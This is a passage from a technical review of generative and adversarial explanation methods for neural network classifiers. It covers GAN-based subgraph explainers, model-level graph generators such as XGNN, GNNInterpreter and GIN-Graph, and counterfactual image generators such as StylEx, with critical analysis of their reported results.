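When the real examples are reference explanations, giving every edge a weight of 1 no longer works, because the result would not look like a ranked reference. In this design, the adversarial term prevents the generator from returning the whole graph, which the f-term alone would allow. A simple penalty on the size of the explanation, like the limit GNNExplainer uses, would also prevent this.

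Li and colleagues added the comparison of f's outputs because fidelity was unsatisfactory with the adversarial term alone. In the journal version, they report that the first method's explanations were also not accurate enough under the plain adversarial loss. Both discriminators learned from references that came from f's own responses, but the generators still did not follow f closely, which is consistent with the earlier example of a generator that swaps the answers. Neither publication gives the scores without the added term, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

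The f-term may also make up for some of what single-edge deletion misses. In the molecule with two nitro groups, f would give a low score to a reference made of tail bonds, so the squared-error term would push the generator to include at least one nitro group. It would not push the generator to include the second, because one is enough to keep the score at 0.89.

### Results on four datasets

Both methods use the four datasets from the Gem paper. BA-Shapes is a single graph of 700 nodes, made up of a random 300-node network with 80 five-node houses attached. The target model f classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or none of these. Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with 80 six-node rings attached, and f predicts whether a node belongs to a ring. In Mutagenicity and NCI1, f classifies whole molecules.

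The table shows the range of explanation accuracy in the GANExplainer paper across the explanation sizes tested.

| Dataset and number of edges kept | GNNExplainer | Gem | GANExplainer | Sizes at which GANExplainer leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes, 5–9 | 0.794–0.912 | 0.941 | 0.765–1.000 | 4 of 5 |
| Tree-Cycles, 6–10 | 0.200–0.943 | 0.743–0.914 | 0.914–1.000 | 5 of 5 |
| Mutagenicity, 15–30 | 0.698–0.783 | 0.671–0.795 | 0.694–0.786 | 1 of 4 |
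| NCI1, 15–30 | 0.691–0.800 | 0.625–0.813 | 0.664–0.827 | 2 of 4 |

GANExplainer's clearest success is on Tree-Cycles, where it reaches an accuracy of 1.000 with seven edges, compared with 0.7429 for Gem. This result is the source of the claim that GANExplainer improves accuracy by up to 35%. However, all the Tree-Cycles figures are multiples of 1/35, which suggests a small test set of 35 nodes, so the gap would amount to nine nodes.

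With explanations limited to five edges on BA-Shapes, GANExplainer is the least accurate of the three methods, although Li and colleagues write that it gives the most accurate explanations on the synthetic graphs in all cases. Five edges cannot show all of a house motif, which has six. This may be why GANExplainer's accuracy rises from 0.765 to 1.000 when it can keep a sixth edge, but Gem reaches 0.941 with only five.

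On the molecules, GANExplainer leads in only three of eight settings, but its average over the eight is slightly higher, at 0.753 against 0.737 for GNNExplainer and 0.735 for Gem.

For ACGAN-GNNExplainer, Li and colleagues specified the size of a molecule's explanation as a share of the molecule's edges. They also added OrphicX to the comparison, a later explainer from the group behind Gem that is designed to find hidden causal factors. The next table compares ACGAN-GNNExplainer's accuracy with that of the best of its three competitors.

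| Share of edges kept | Mutagenicity: ACGAN-GNNExplainer | Mutagenicity: best competitor | NCI1: ACGAN-GNNExplainer | NCI1: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.618 | 0.618 (GNNExplainer) | 0.657 | 0.596 (GNNExplainer) |
| 60% | 0.604 | 0.601 (Gem) | 0.650 | 0.611 (GNNExplainer) |
| 70% | 0.707 | 0.659 (Gem) | 0.686 | 0.684 (Gem) |
| 80% | 0.767 | 0.724 (Gem) | 0.793 | 0.762 (GNNExplainer) |
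| 90% | 0.790 | 0.811 (OrphicX) | 0.845 | 0.832 (Gem) |

ACGAN-GNNExplainer leads in eight of these ten settings and ties in another. On NCI1 it also has the best Fidelity-plus and Fidelity-minus at every size. Its leads on Mutagenicity at 60% and on NCI1 at 70% are only one molecule each, given test sets of about 434 and 411 molecules. Its largest lead, on NCI1 at 50%, is 25 molecules.

Results on the synthetic graphs are mixed. ACGAN-GNNExplainer is more accurate than every other method at only one of the five explanation sizes on BA-Shapes and one of the five on Tree-Cycles. Gem does better with small explanations on BA-Shapes, and OrphicX is at least as accurate as ACGAN-GNNExplainer at four of the five sizes on Tree-Cycles.

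The explanations of molecules are also large. An average molecule in either dataset has about 30 atoms and slightly more than 30 bonds, so even the smallest explanations keep around half of it. On NCI1, whose two classes are about equally common, half the molecule leads to the right prediction in 66% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

If the 10% of edges that an explainer ranks lowest are unimportant, removing them should barely change f's predictions. Explanation accuracy and Fidelity-minus add up to about 0.87 for each method on both molecule datasets, just as they add up to 0.94 on BA-Shapes, so f probably classifies about 87% of the whole molecules correctly. Removing the 10% of edges that ACGAN-GNNExplainer ranks lowest reduces accuracy on Mutagenicity to 79%. Either some of those edges mattered to f, or f handles incomplete molecules badly in general.

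The two adversarial methods can be compared because the journal version reports the same scores for GNNExplainer and Gem on the molecule datasets as the ACGAN-GNNExplainer paper. On Mutagenicity, the second method is more accurate than the first at all five sizes, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. On NCI1, it is more accurate at three sizes, equal at one and less accurate at one, where it scores 0.686 and the first method scores 0.711. These modest gains could come from the class labels, the deeper discriminator or the changed adversarial loss.

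### Are the explanations more consistent than Gem's?

GANExplainer's accuracy is much less even across explanation sizes than Gem's on BA-Shapes. It is somewhat more even on the other three datasets, varying by 9 points on Tree-Cycles (17 for Gem), 9 on Mutagenicity (12 for Gem) and 16 on NCI1 (19 for Gem). ACGAN-GNNExplainer shows the same pattern. GNNExplainer, which has neither a generator nor a discriminator, varies least on both molecule datasets. Evenness across sizes is a questionable goal, because a larger explanation gives f more of the graph and should usually score higher.

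Variation between training runs would be a better test. The papers don't report it directly, but they repeat some experiments. Here is Gem's accuracy on Tree-Cycles according to four sets of results:

| Source of Gem's scores | 6 edges | 7 edges | 8 edges | 9 edges | 10 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem paper | 0.861 | 0.875 | 0.925 | 0.939 | 0.954 |
| GANExplainer paper | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.886 | 0.914 |
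| ACGAN-GNNExplainer paper, repeated in the journal version | 0.714 | 0.829 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.886 |
| Journal version, comparison with the first adversarial method | 0.714 | 0.829 | 0.571 | 0.829 | 0.943 |

The journal version contains two different scores for Gem with eight edges, 0.714 and 0.571. The difference may mean that Gem is unstable, as the adversarial papers claim. But all three sets of scores from the later papers are lower than those in the Gem paper, so the later experiments may also have trained it less well. The target models and test nodes may differ too. GANExplainer's perfect score would be a relative improvement of 14%, not 35%, over the 0.875 that Lin and colleagues report for seven edges.

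The first adversarial method doesn't look especially stable either. Its accuracy with five edges on BA-Shapes is 0.765 in the original paper and 0.676 in the journal version, but the two versions describe the method differently, so it's unclear whether they tested the same one.

The journal version's results look more like single runs than the averages of five runs described in its captions. Two of the captions mention standard deviations that the tables don't contain. Most of the ACGAN-GNNExplainer scores are identical to those in the earlier conference paper, whose captions don't mention repeated runs. On the synthetic graphs, the accuracies also correspond to whole numbers of test nodes out of 34 or 35, whereas averages of five differing runs would often fall in between. In one NCI1 row, OrphicX's accuracy has changed from 0.547 to 0.650, the same as ACGAN-GNNExplainer's, while OrphicX's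 Fidelity scores are unchanged. This is probably a copying error.

### Gem as a comparison without a discriminator

GANExplainer started from Gem and added a discriminator, but it also changed other things, so any difference between their results may not come from the discriminator alone. Gem learns by comparing each graph's weights with that graph's own reference, and its loss is computed without running f on the generated explanation. GANExplainer runs f on every explanation and penalises a change in the output, which is close to what explanation accuracy measures. Its encoder also has at least twice as many layers as Gem's. ACGAN-GNNExplainer adds f's predicted label as an input and computes its references slightly differently.

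The f-term seems at least as likely to explain the gains. It is the only component the researchers report adding because the results were poor without it. A fair test would keep the generator, the references and the f-term, and replace the discriminator with an edge-by-edge comparison or a size penalty. The two original papers, the journal version and the thesis chapters on the two methods contain no such experiment.

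The result tables for the adversarial methods also lack a comparison with the references themselves, although Lin and colleagues point out that single-edge deletion can explain a graph directly. If the references scored higher than the generator on test molecules, the generator would only be a faster, less accurate substitute. Lower scores for the references would be good evidence that the f-term corrects their mistakes.

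### Costs and later work

Li and colleagues say that ACGAN-GNNExplainer needs many training graphs and a lot of time to compute the references. For Mutagenicity, deleting each bond in the roughly 3,470 training molecules takes more than 100,000 runs of f before training can begin. This is worthwhile only if the user has many graphs to explain, because deleting each bond in a single molecule takes only about 30 runs. The case for a generator is stronger when each graph has thousands of edges.

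The original paper claimed consistently high accuracy for the first method on all datasets, but in the thesis Li describes it as "lacking the necessary accuracy and reliability to produce meaningful results" on real-world data. Li also criticises ACGAN-GNNExplainer for ignoring whether its explanations are equally good for different groups of people.

The thesis's third method, fairCFE, generates counterfactuals without a discriminator. It fits a decoder to each graph separately, so it needs neither reference explanations nor a training set. Granger-style deletion is also still used for subgraph explanations. *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (2025) uses a Granger-causal explainer to find the edges that most affect whether a graph network classifies a node as fraudulent.

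## How does a generator build an example of what a model looks for in a class?

A class-level explanation doesn't start from a particular input, so the generator has to build the whole example. If it only maximises the score that f gives for the class, the result tends to be unrecognisable. This is because only a tiny share of all possible images or graphs resembles the training data, and training does little to control how f scores the rest. Explainers therefore also push the generator towards realistic examples, for instance with a discriminator. As a result, a feature of the example may come from the real data and not from f.

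### Recognisable images

The problem first came up with image classifiers. A technique called activation maximisation starts from a random image and repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the output of one neuron, such as the output for "candle". Without further constraints, this produces images that excite the neuron strongly but look like nothing in particular. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched among the inputs of an image generator G instead of among pixels:

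maximise Φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ over the code y

Φ is the neuron's activation and λ is 0.005. The weights of both networks stay fixed and only the code y changes, so the search can find only images that G can generate. G was trained beforehand, partly with an adversarial loss, to reconstruct real photographs from the internal features of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The search does not use the discriminator from that training.

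If the image for "lawn mower" contains grass, the neuron may respond to grass, or G may tend to draw it. To separate these explanations, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They cut the altered images into quarters and shuffled them for one classifier, swapped their colour channels for another, and blurred them for the third. With the same G, the neurons for altered classes produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurred images. This is good evidence that the broad structure of the images comes from the neurons, although it doesn't show where a detail like the grass comes from. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was.

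A follow-up, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), added a prior on the code. According to *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), this keeps the search closer to realistic images.

### Building a graph edge by edge

For graphs, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, trained a generator by reinforcement learning, which needs only f's scores and no gradient through the edges. The generator starts from a single atom and adds one edge per step, either between two existing atoms or to a new one. The reward for a step is

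(P(class) − 1/ℓ) + λ₁ · (average of the same quantity over random completions) + λ₂ · (rule term)

where ℓ is the number of classes. Suppose there are two classes, f gives the partial molecule a probability of 0.8, and the ten random completions average 0.9. With λ₁ = 1 and no broken rules, the step earns 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. On molecules, a broken rule, such as an atom with too many bonds, makes the whole reward −1, and the generator takes the step back.

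Yuan and colleagues tested XGNN on MUTAG, whose molecules average 18 atoms and 20 bonds. MUTAG is a different collection from Mutagenicity. The examples generated for "mutagenic" often contained carbon rings and NO2 groups, and those for "non-mutagenic" often contained chlorine. But when the generator had to start from a chlorine atom, it still found a molecule that f classified as mutagenic. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may expose a limitation of f. It could also mean that chlorine never mattered much to f and that they had read too much into the earlier examples. *XInsight* (2023) criticises XGNN for giving only a single highest-reward explanation, which makes such questions hard to resolve.

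### Learning a probability for every edge

The rules in XGNN require someone who knows the subject to write them. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, replaced them with a comparison inside f:

maximise (f's score for the class) + μ · cos(ψ(g), average ψ of the class)

Here ψ(g) is the list of numbers that f uses to represent the whole graph g. The cosine is close to 1 when f represents g much as it represents an average training graph of the class. The weight μ is 1 on most datasets and 10 on MUTAG.

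GNNInterpreter learns a probability θ for every possible edge. Drawing an edge as present or absent would block the gradient, so Wang and Shen draw a number between 0 and 1 instead:

a = σ((log(θ/(1 − θ)) + log(ε/(1 − ε))) / τ)

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the sigmoid function, and the temperature τ is 0.2. For θ = 0.7, a draw of ε = 0.4 gives a = 0.90, and ε = 0.2 gives a = 0.06. The result exceeds 0.5 in exactly 70% of draws, and the low temperature pushes most values close to 0 or 1. Because the randomness is all in ε, the gradient can pass through a to θ. This is the two-option case of the Gumbel-Softmax method, which handles choices among several options, such as atom types, in the same way.

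GNNInterpreter took 12 seconds per class on MUTAG, compared with 128 for XGNN. Its example of the mutagenic class contained five NO2 groups. When Wang and Shen removed the similarity term, f's score rose considerably but the NO2 groups disappeared. But similarity to an average doesn't guarantee a sensible molecule. *MAGE* (Yu and Gao, 2025) reports that XGNN and GNNInterpreter often miss valid structures such as rings, and it builds its own explanations from motifs instead.

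### GIN-Graph

Yue, Qu and Gan (2025), in *GIN-Graph*, use a discriminator as the source of realism. The generator turns random noise z into two tables, one for the edges and one for the atom types, and Gumbel-Softmax sampling makes both nearly discrete. The discriminator is a graph network that compares the results with real graphs from the dataset, apparently only those of the target class. It uses the unbounded Wasserstein score, and minimises

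E[D(G(z))] − E[D(x)] + α(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²

The first two terms reward a gap between the scores of real and generated graphs. The third, the gradient penalty, prevents the discriminator from widening this gap indefinitely by scaling up all its scores. It keeps the slope of D close to 1 at points x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)G(z), which are mixtures of a real and a generated graph. If ε = 0.3, a bond that exists only in the real graph has a value of 0.3 in the mixture.

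The generator minimises

−E[D(G(z))] + λ · (−log P(class))

where P(class) is f's probability for the generated graph. As in the subgraph explainers, f enters the generator's loss through a separate term. This one soon runs out of influence. It is 0.105 when f's probability is 0.90 and only 0.010 when the probability is 0.99, so a graph that f already classifies with confidence has little more to gain from it, and the discriminator shapes the remaining details. GNNInterpreter maximises f's score before its conversion to a probability. That score has no ceiling, which may be why its example accumulates NO2 groups while GIN-Graph's examples look more like ordinary molecules.

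Yue and colleagues distinguish an explanation of the model from an explanation of the dataset, and note that the two look alike if the model f has learned the dataset's patterns perfectly. With λ = 0, GIN-Graph would generate only explanations of the dataset.

### Pruning the real graphs

In Motif, one of Wang and Shen's synthetic datasets, f has to recognise a motif of four or five nodes in graphs that average 57 nodes. If the discriminator is trained on these graphs, the generator learns to produce large graphs in which the motif is a small detail. Yue and colleagues therefore shrink the real graphs first. They remove about 10% of the nodes at random, run f on what remains, and either keep the smaller graph or try again, depending on the result. They stop after a fixed number of successes or failures.

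As printed, the rule keeps a removal if f's probability for the class falls. That would favour destroying the motif, the opposite of the stated aim. The motifs survived under every setting that Yue and colleagues show, so their code presumably keeps a removal when the probability does not fall. Even the most aggressive setting left some extra nodes around each motif.

Pruning lets f influence what the discriminator treats as real, much as edge deletion lets it influence the reference explanations in the previous section. But pruning can also damage the examples. On MUTAG, the pruned molecules tended to keep their NO2 groups but lose their carbon rings, so Yue and colleagues used pruning only for Motif and for Cyclicity, a dataset in which the class depends on the colour of a cycle's edges.

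### The validation score

Yue and colleagues found that a high probability from f, even with a high cosine similarity, doesn't make an explanation meaningful. Their classifier gave two absurd graphs a probability of nearly 100% for Non-Mutagen, and both had a similarity above 0.9. One had bonds between almost all pairs of atoms, while the other was little more than a chain. They therefore added a third quantity, the number of edges per node, x, and defined a validation score:

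v = ∛(s · p · d), with d = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here s is the similarity, p is f's probability, and d is the degree score, which compares x with its mean μ and standard deviation σ among the real graphs of the class. The product is low if any factor is low. For Non-Mutagen, μ is 1.12 and σ is 0.044. The table gives the score for four hypothetical graphs, all with s = 0.95 and p = 0.99.

| Graph | Atoms | Bonds | x | d | v |
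|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete | 10 | 40 | 4.00 | below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ | 0.00 |
| Chain | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.000004 | 0.02 |
| Carbon ring with one chlorine atom | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.024 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary molecule | 18 | 20 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The near-complete graph and the chain get low scores, as intended, but so does the carbon ring with one chlorine atom, which is a real compound, chlorobenzene. Any connected molecule with a single ring has exactly as many bonds as atoms, so its score for this class can't exceed 0.29, however well it represents what f relies on. The degree score measures whether a graph is typical of the class, which is a much narrower requirement than being chemically possible.

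### Results on four datasets

Yue and colleagues compared GIN-Graph with GNNInterpreter on the same classifiers. For each class, they report the average validation score of the ten best explanations and of the hundred best.

| Dataset and class | Top 10, GIN-Graph | Top 10, GNNInterpreter | Top 100, GIN-Graph | Top 100, GNNInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, Mutagen | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.876 | 0.417 |
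| MUTAG, Non-Mutagen | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.751 | 0.675 |
| Shape, Lollipop | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.924 | 0.782 |
| Shape, Wheel | 0.949 | 0.960 | 0.765 | 0.486 |
| Shape, Grid | 0.998 | 0.981 | 0.969 | 0.671 |
| Shape, Star | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.986 | 0.323 |
| Motif, House | 0.970 | 0.119 | 0.748 | 0.012 |
| Motif, House-X | 0.934 | 0.090 | 0.675 | 0.009 |
| Motif, Complete-4 | 0.914 | 0.150 | 0.704 | 0.141 |
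| Motif, Complete-5 | 0.813 | 0.477 | 0.698 | 0.049 |
| Cyclicity, Red Cyclic | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.606 | 0.260 |
| Cyclicity, Green Cyclic | 0.007 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Cyclicity, Acyclic | 0.004 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

GIN-Graph's largest lead over GNNInterpreter is on Motif, where it scores 0.970 on the House class against GNNInterpreter's 0.119. On MUTAG and Shape, the two methods' ten best explanations score similarly, and GNNInterpreter is slightly ahead on Wheel, although Yue and colleagues write that GIN-Graph consistently outperformed it. The gap is wider in the top 100, but GNNInterpreter's candidates came from 1,000 different combinations of settings, many of them presumably poor, while GIN-Graph's came from ten runs that produced 100 graphs each. The comparison therefore partly reflects how sensitive GNNInterpreter is to its settings. That sensitivity is a disadvantage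 for users, but it is not the same as producing worse explanations. Yue and colleagues also say they couldn't reproduce all of Wang and Shen's results, partly because the original datasets had been lost.

Both methods fail on two of the three Cyclicity classes. Yue and colleagues describe GIN-Graph's examples for Green Cyclic and Acyclic as acceptable, but they score only 0.007 and 0.004. The degree score may partly explain this. Wang and Shen's procedure for generating the dataset leaves at most one cycle in each graph, so x is almost always very close to 1, and σ should be tiny. A generated graph with a few extra edges would then score close to zero even if f classified it correctly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the procedure is the same for red and green, yet Red Cyclic scores 0.986.

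On MUTAG, neither method recovers both NO2 and NH2. GIN-Graph's examples do show carbon structures, but a discriminator trained on real molecules will lead the generator to produce those whether or not f uses them.

### Who decides what a good explanation looks like?

Yue and colleagues display the best of a large number of candidates, which they chose by "observation and prior knowledge of the datasets". They applied the same criterion to both methods, so the choice doesn't obviously favour GIN-Graph. But someone who knows that the House class contains houses will pick a graph with a house in it. If f also responded to something else, the candidates that showed this would be the most likely to be discarded.

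The validation score has a similar bias. Two of its three factors, s and d, reward resemblance to the training data, and GIN-Graph's discriminator trains the generator to produce that resemblance. Only p measures f's prediction, although s uses f's internal representation to compare the graph with real examples. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025), which replaces the adversarial generator with a diffusion model, reports predictive faithfulness and ground-truth faithfulness separately, so a reader can at least see when f's prediction and the expected pattern disagree.

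In Wang and Shen's experiments, GNNInterpreter produced an explanation that looked strange but turned out to be right about the model, f. One class in the Motif dataset is House-X, a house whose square has both diagonals. GNNInterpreter generated a graph that wasn't House-X, but f assigned it to that class with a probability of 1. Wang and Shen found a rule that both graphs satisfied, about the number and colours of each node's neighbours, and drew eight other wrong motifs that also satisfied it. They attached each of these to the same 5,000 base graphs. Depending on the motif, f classified between 2,749 and 4,403 of the 5,000 as House-X, compared with 4,990 for the correct motif.

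This classifier had a test accuracy of 99.6%, so ordinary testing had not revealed the problem. A method that could generate only perfect House-X motifs would not have revealed it either. GIN-Graph generates the correct motif for this class, which Yue and colleagues count as a success, but its discriminator had learned from pruned graphs that contained that motif. The classifier in their experiments may not have had the same fault, but if it did, the realistic explanation would have concealed it.

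The rule that people infer from an odd example also needs testing. For Complete-4, a motif of four nodes all connected to one another, Wang and Shen found seven wrong motifs that fitted their proposed rule. The classifier accepted six of them in about 60% of cases, but the seventh in only 2 of 5,000. Their rule was therefore close to what the classifier uses, but not the same.

The two absurd Non-Mutagen graphs may have a similar explanation. Wang and Shen attached between zero and five NO2 groups to 1,000 small random graphs and counted how many their MUTAG classifier labelled mutagenic:

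| NO2 groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled mutagenic, out of 1,000 | 16 | 35 | 83 | 242 | 604 | 929 |

Their classifier seems to predict non-mutagenic by default and mutagenic only when there is enough evidence, in this case about four NO2 groups. If the classifier that Yue and colleagues used behaves the same way, a chain of atoms illustrates Non-Mutagen well, because almost anything without NO2 would. Filtering it out makes the explanations look more like real molecules but removes the clue that the class has no pattern of its own.

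Even so, not every absurd graph is informative. A user who will only give f real molecules may not care how it classifies a graph in which almost every atom is bonded to every other. The House-X lookalikes matter more because a small change to a real graph could produce one.

### Removing the motif

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues removed the motif from each graph in Motif and ran f again. This experiment used neither the generator nor the validation score.

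| Class | Accuracy with the motif | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| House | 99.21% | 0.17% |
| House-X | 99.80% | 0.00% |
| Complete-4 | 99.13% | 0.00% |
| Complete-5 | 100.00% | 0.00% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the graph's original class, so the collapse shows that f needs something in the motif and can't identify the class from the rest of the graph. This result doesn't depend on any explainer, so it can be used to check one. If GIN-Graph had generated a pattern from the background for the House class, this experiment would have contradicted it, however high the pattern's validation score.

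Yue and colleagues conclude that the motifs are the only critical patterns for f. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because it removes the whole motif at once. A classifier that accepted the House-X lookalikes would show the same collapse, since removing the motif also removes the features the lookalikes share with it. Testing whether f needs the exact motif would require attaching near-misses to the same base graphs, as Wang and Shen did, but Yue and colleagues report no such test for the classifier behind GIN-Graph's Motif results. They also infer that the bare motifs are not the subgraphs that maximise f's class probability, because the motifs lie far from the real graphs of their classes in a two-dimensional plot of f's internal representations.

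## How does a generator change an input until the model changes its answer?

A counterfactual is an altered version of a real input, so a reader can compare the two. If f classifies a face as not smiling and the altered version as smiling, some difference between the pictures changed f's answer. The comparison is useful only if the generator left the rest of the face unchanged. The generator therefore has to change f's score and produce realistic results while altering the input as little as possible. Designs differ most in how they keep the change small.

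### Moving a face along f's scale

The system that Singla and colleagues built for images has four networks. An encoder E compresses the image x into a code, and a generator G turns the code and a bin number c into a new image. The discriminator D judges whether the image is realistic for that bin, and f scores it. The explanation is

I(x, δ) = G(E(x), c(x, δ))

where c(x, δ) is the bin that contains the requested score, f(x) + δ.

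Suppose f gives a face a score of 0.1 for smiling, and five bins of width 0.2 cover the range from 0 to 1. The encoder converts the face to a code once, and the generator runs on that code five times, once for each bin, to produce images that f should score at about 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Bin 1 should reproduce the original face, and f's answer should change to "smiling" between the third and fourth images. Errors don't accumulate because the generator makes each image from the original code rather than the previous image.

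The image for bin 5 shows what each part of the training loss does. The discriminator receives this image with the number 5 and, as described earlier, real faces with their own bins. Its output has two parts:

D(x, c) = ψ(φ(x)) + Σ_{i<c} v_i · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is a list of features that D computes from the image. The first term, ψ(φ(x)), scores realism regardless of the bin. The sum scores how well the image fits the bin, using one learned vector v_i for each boundary between neighbouring bins. Bin 5 uses all four vectors and bin 4 uses the first three, so neighbouring bins share most of their terms. This builds in the order of the bins, which D would otherwise have to learn from examples. The design adapts the projection discriminator, a 2018 method for giving labels to a GAN.

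The second loss term compares the requested score p with the score q that f actually gives, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For p = 0.9, the loss is 0.226 if f scores the new face at 0.6 and 0.011 if f scores it at 0.85. As in ACGAN-GNNExplainer, the generator learns from this term through f's gradient.

The last two terms protect the rest of the face. With x₅ for the generated smiling face, they are

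‖x − G(E(x), 1)‖₁ and ‖x − G(E(x₅), 1)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. The first, the reconstruction loss, penalises any change when the user asks for none. The second is the cycle loss. It encodes the smiling face, asks for bin 1 again and compares the result with the original. If the generator had also changed the shape of the nose, the encoder would have to recover the old nose from a picture that no longer shows it, so leaving the nose alone is the easiest way to reduce the loss. Singla and colleagues give these two terms a weight of 100, and the adversarial and f-terms a weight of 1.

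The cycle loss comes from CycleGAN, a 2017 method for translating between two collections of images without matched pairs, and it doesn't depend on a classifier. *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zia, Nisar and Murtaza, 2023) uses it to turn a scan showing disease into a healthy scan of the same patient. The system has discriminators and a cycle loss but no classifier f, so its output illustrates how healthy and diseased scans differ in the data but doesn't explain any model's decision.

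The cycle loss also never compares x₅ with x directly. In principle, a generator could change the hair colour and hide the old colour in a faint pattern of pixels that the encoder can read. The cycle loss would then be low even though the hair had visibly changed.

### Measuring realism and identity

Singla and colleagues measure realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a 2017 score for which lower is better. The Inception classifier turns every image into a list of features. FID summarises the features of the real images by their mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r, does the same for the generated images, and computes

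FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones had 3 and 1, the FID would be 4 + 1 = 5. The score compares two collections of images, so it can't be used to check whether a generated face still belongs to the right person, and it doesn't involve f.

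They use two other measures for identity. Latent closeness is the share of generated images whose code is closer to the code of their own original than to the code of any image generated from another original. Face verification is the share of generated faces that a separate face-recognition network matches to the original person.

The experiments use CelebA, which has about 200,000 celebrity photographs, and CheXpert, which has 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,000 patients. For the X-rays, f detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The comparison method, xGEM, trains an autoencoder on images and then searches for a code that decodes to an image that f classifies differently.

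| Measure and method | Smiling | Young | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, xGEM | 106.3 | 117.9 | 326.3 |
| FID, Singla and colleagues | 35.8 | 53.4 | 58.1 |
| Latent closeness, xGEM | 88.2% | 89.5% | 2.2% |
| Latent closeness, Singla and colleagues | 88.0% | 81.6% | 27.9% |
| Face verification, xGEM | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Face verification, Singla and colleagues | 85.3% | 72.2% | – |

The adversarial method has a much better FID on all three tasks. However, xGEM's type of autoencoder is known for blurry images, and Singla and colleagues ran it with default settings after extending its network from 64×64 to 128×128 pixels, so the result shows only that their images are more realistic than those of this particular autoencoder. FID also depends on the number of images and the choice of real ones, which makes values from different papers hard to compare. *Conditional Generative Models for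 Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues, 2021) reports an FID of 5.76 for altered CelebA faces at the same resolution, but this doesn't mean that its faces are six times more realistic.

By latent closeness, xGEM preserves identity about as well as the adversarial method, but the face-recognition network recognises none of its faces. Latent closeness compares codes from an encoder, and xGEM is trained to keep those codes close together, so even a blurry face can score well. The face-recognition figure of 85.3% for smiling is therefore better evidence of preserved identity than the latent-closeness figure of 88.0%. The lower figure for age is unsurprising, because ageing alters the whole face.

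X-rays have no equivalent of face verification, and latent closeness drops to 27.9%. That figure slightly overstates the problem because another X-ray of the same patient counts as a wrong match. But Singla and colleagues observe that the generated X-rays keep the size and shape of the lungs and don't reliably retain breast anatomy or the shape of the collar bones. Someone comparing two such X-rays can't rule out that f responded to the collar bones.

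They check model agreement by plotting f's score for each generated image against the requested score. The match is almost perfect for age and looser for smiling and cardiomegaly. They come closer to testing what f relies on by taking the pixels that differ most between the two ends of a series, replacing them in the original image with random values and measuring the drop in f's accuracy. The drop is much larger than for randomly chosen pixels and similar to the drop for pixels that established methods highlight as important. This suggests that the generator makes its changes in places that matter to f, although a face with patches of random pixels is unlike the images f was trained on.

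### Splitting the change into attributes

A series of faces can change several features at once. If the smile also narrows the eyes and lifts the cheeks, the series doesn't show which of these changes affected f's output. *Explaining in Style* (2021), from researchers at Google, presents StylEx, which changes one feature at a time.

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator whose layers take their settings from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. A single coordinate often controls one visible feature, such as whether a mouth is open. But an ordinary StyleGAN2 learns only from images, so it may have no coordinate for a feature that f uses.

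The Google researchers therefore bring f into the training. An encoder turns an image x into a code, and the generator computes the style coordinates from this code together with f(x). It then tries to reproduce the image. With x′ for the copy, the loss is

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + KL(f(x′) ‖ f(x))

L_adv is the adversarial loss, and L_reg is a standard penalty that makes StyleGAN2 behave more smoothly. L_rec adds up three differences between x and x′: in their pixels, in the features of a network that approximates human perception, and in their codes. The last term of the full loss compares f's outputs for x and x′. A tiny lesion in a retinal photograph covers so few pixels that leaving it out of x′ barely affects L_rec. But if f relies on the lesion, leaving it out changes f's output, which increases the last term.

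This loss trains the generator only to copy images, and the counterfactuals come from a search afterwards. The search, called AttFind, looks for coordinates that raise f's score for a class y:

1. Take a set of images that f does not assign to y. For each image and each style coordinate, move the coordinate up and then down, generate both results and record how much f's score for y changes.
2. Average these changes over the images. Ignore a coordinate if moving it either way raises the average score.
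3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove every image whose score rose by more than a threshold t when this coordinate moved, because the coordinate is enough to explain it.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining images, until none are left or the search has found M coordinates.

The scores are logits, f's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The table gives hypothetical increases in the logit for "dog" for three photographs of cats, with y = dog and t = 2.

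| Change | Cat A | Cat B | Cat C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pupils | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.87 |
| Open mouth | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.73 |
| Dropped ears | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.90 |

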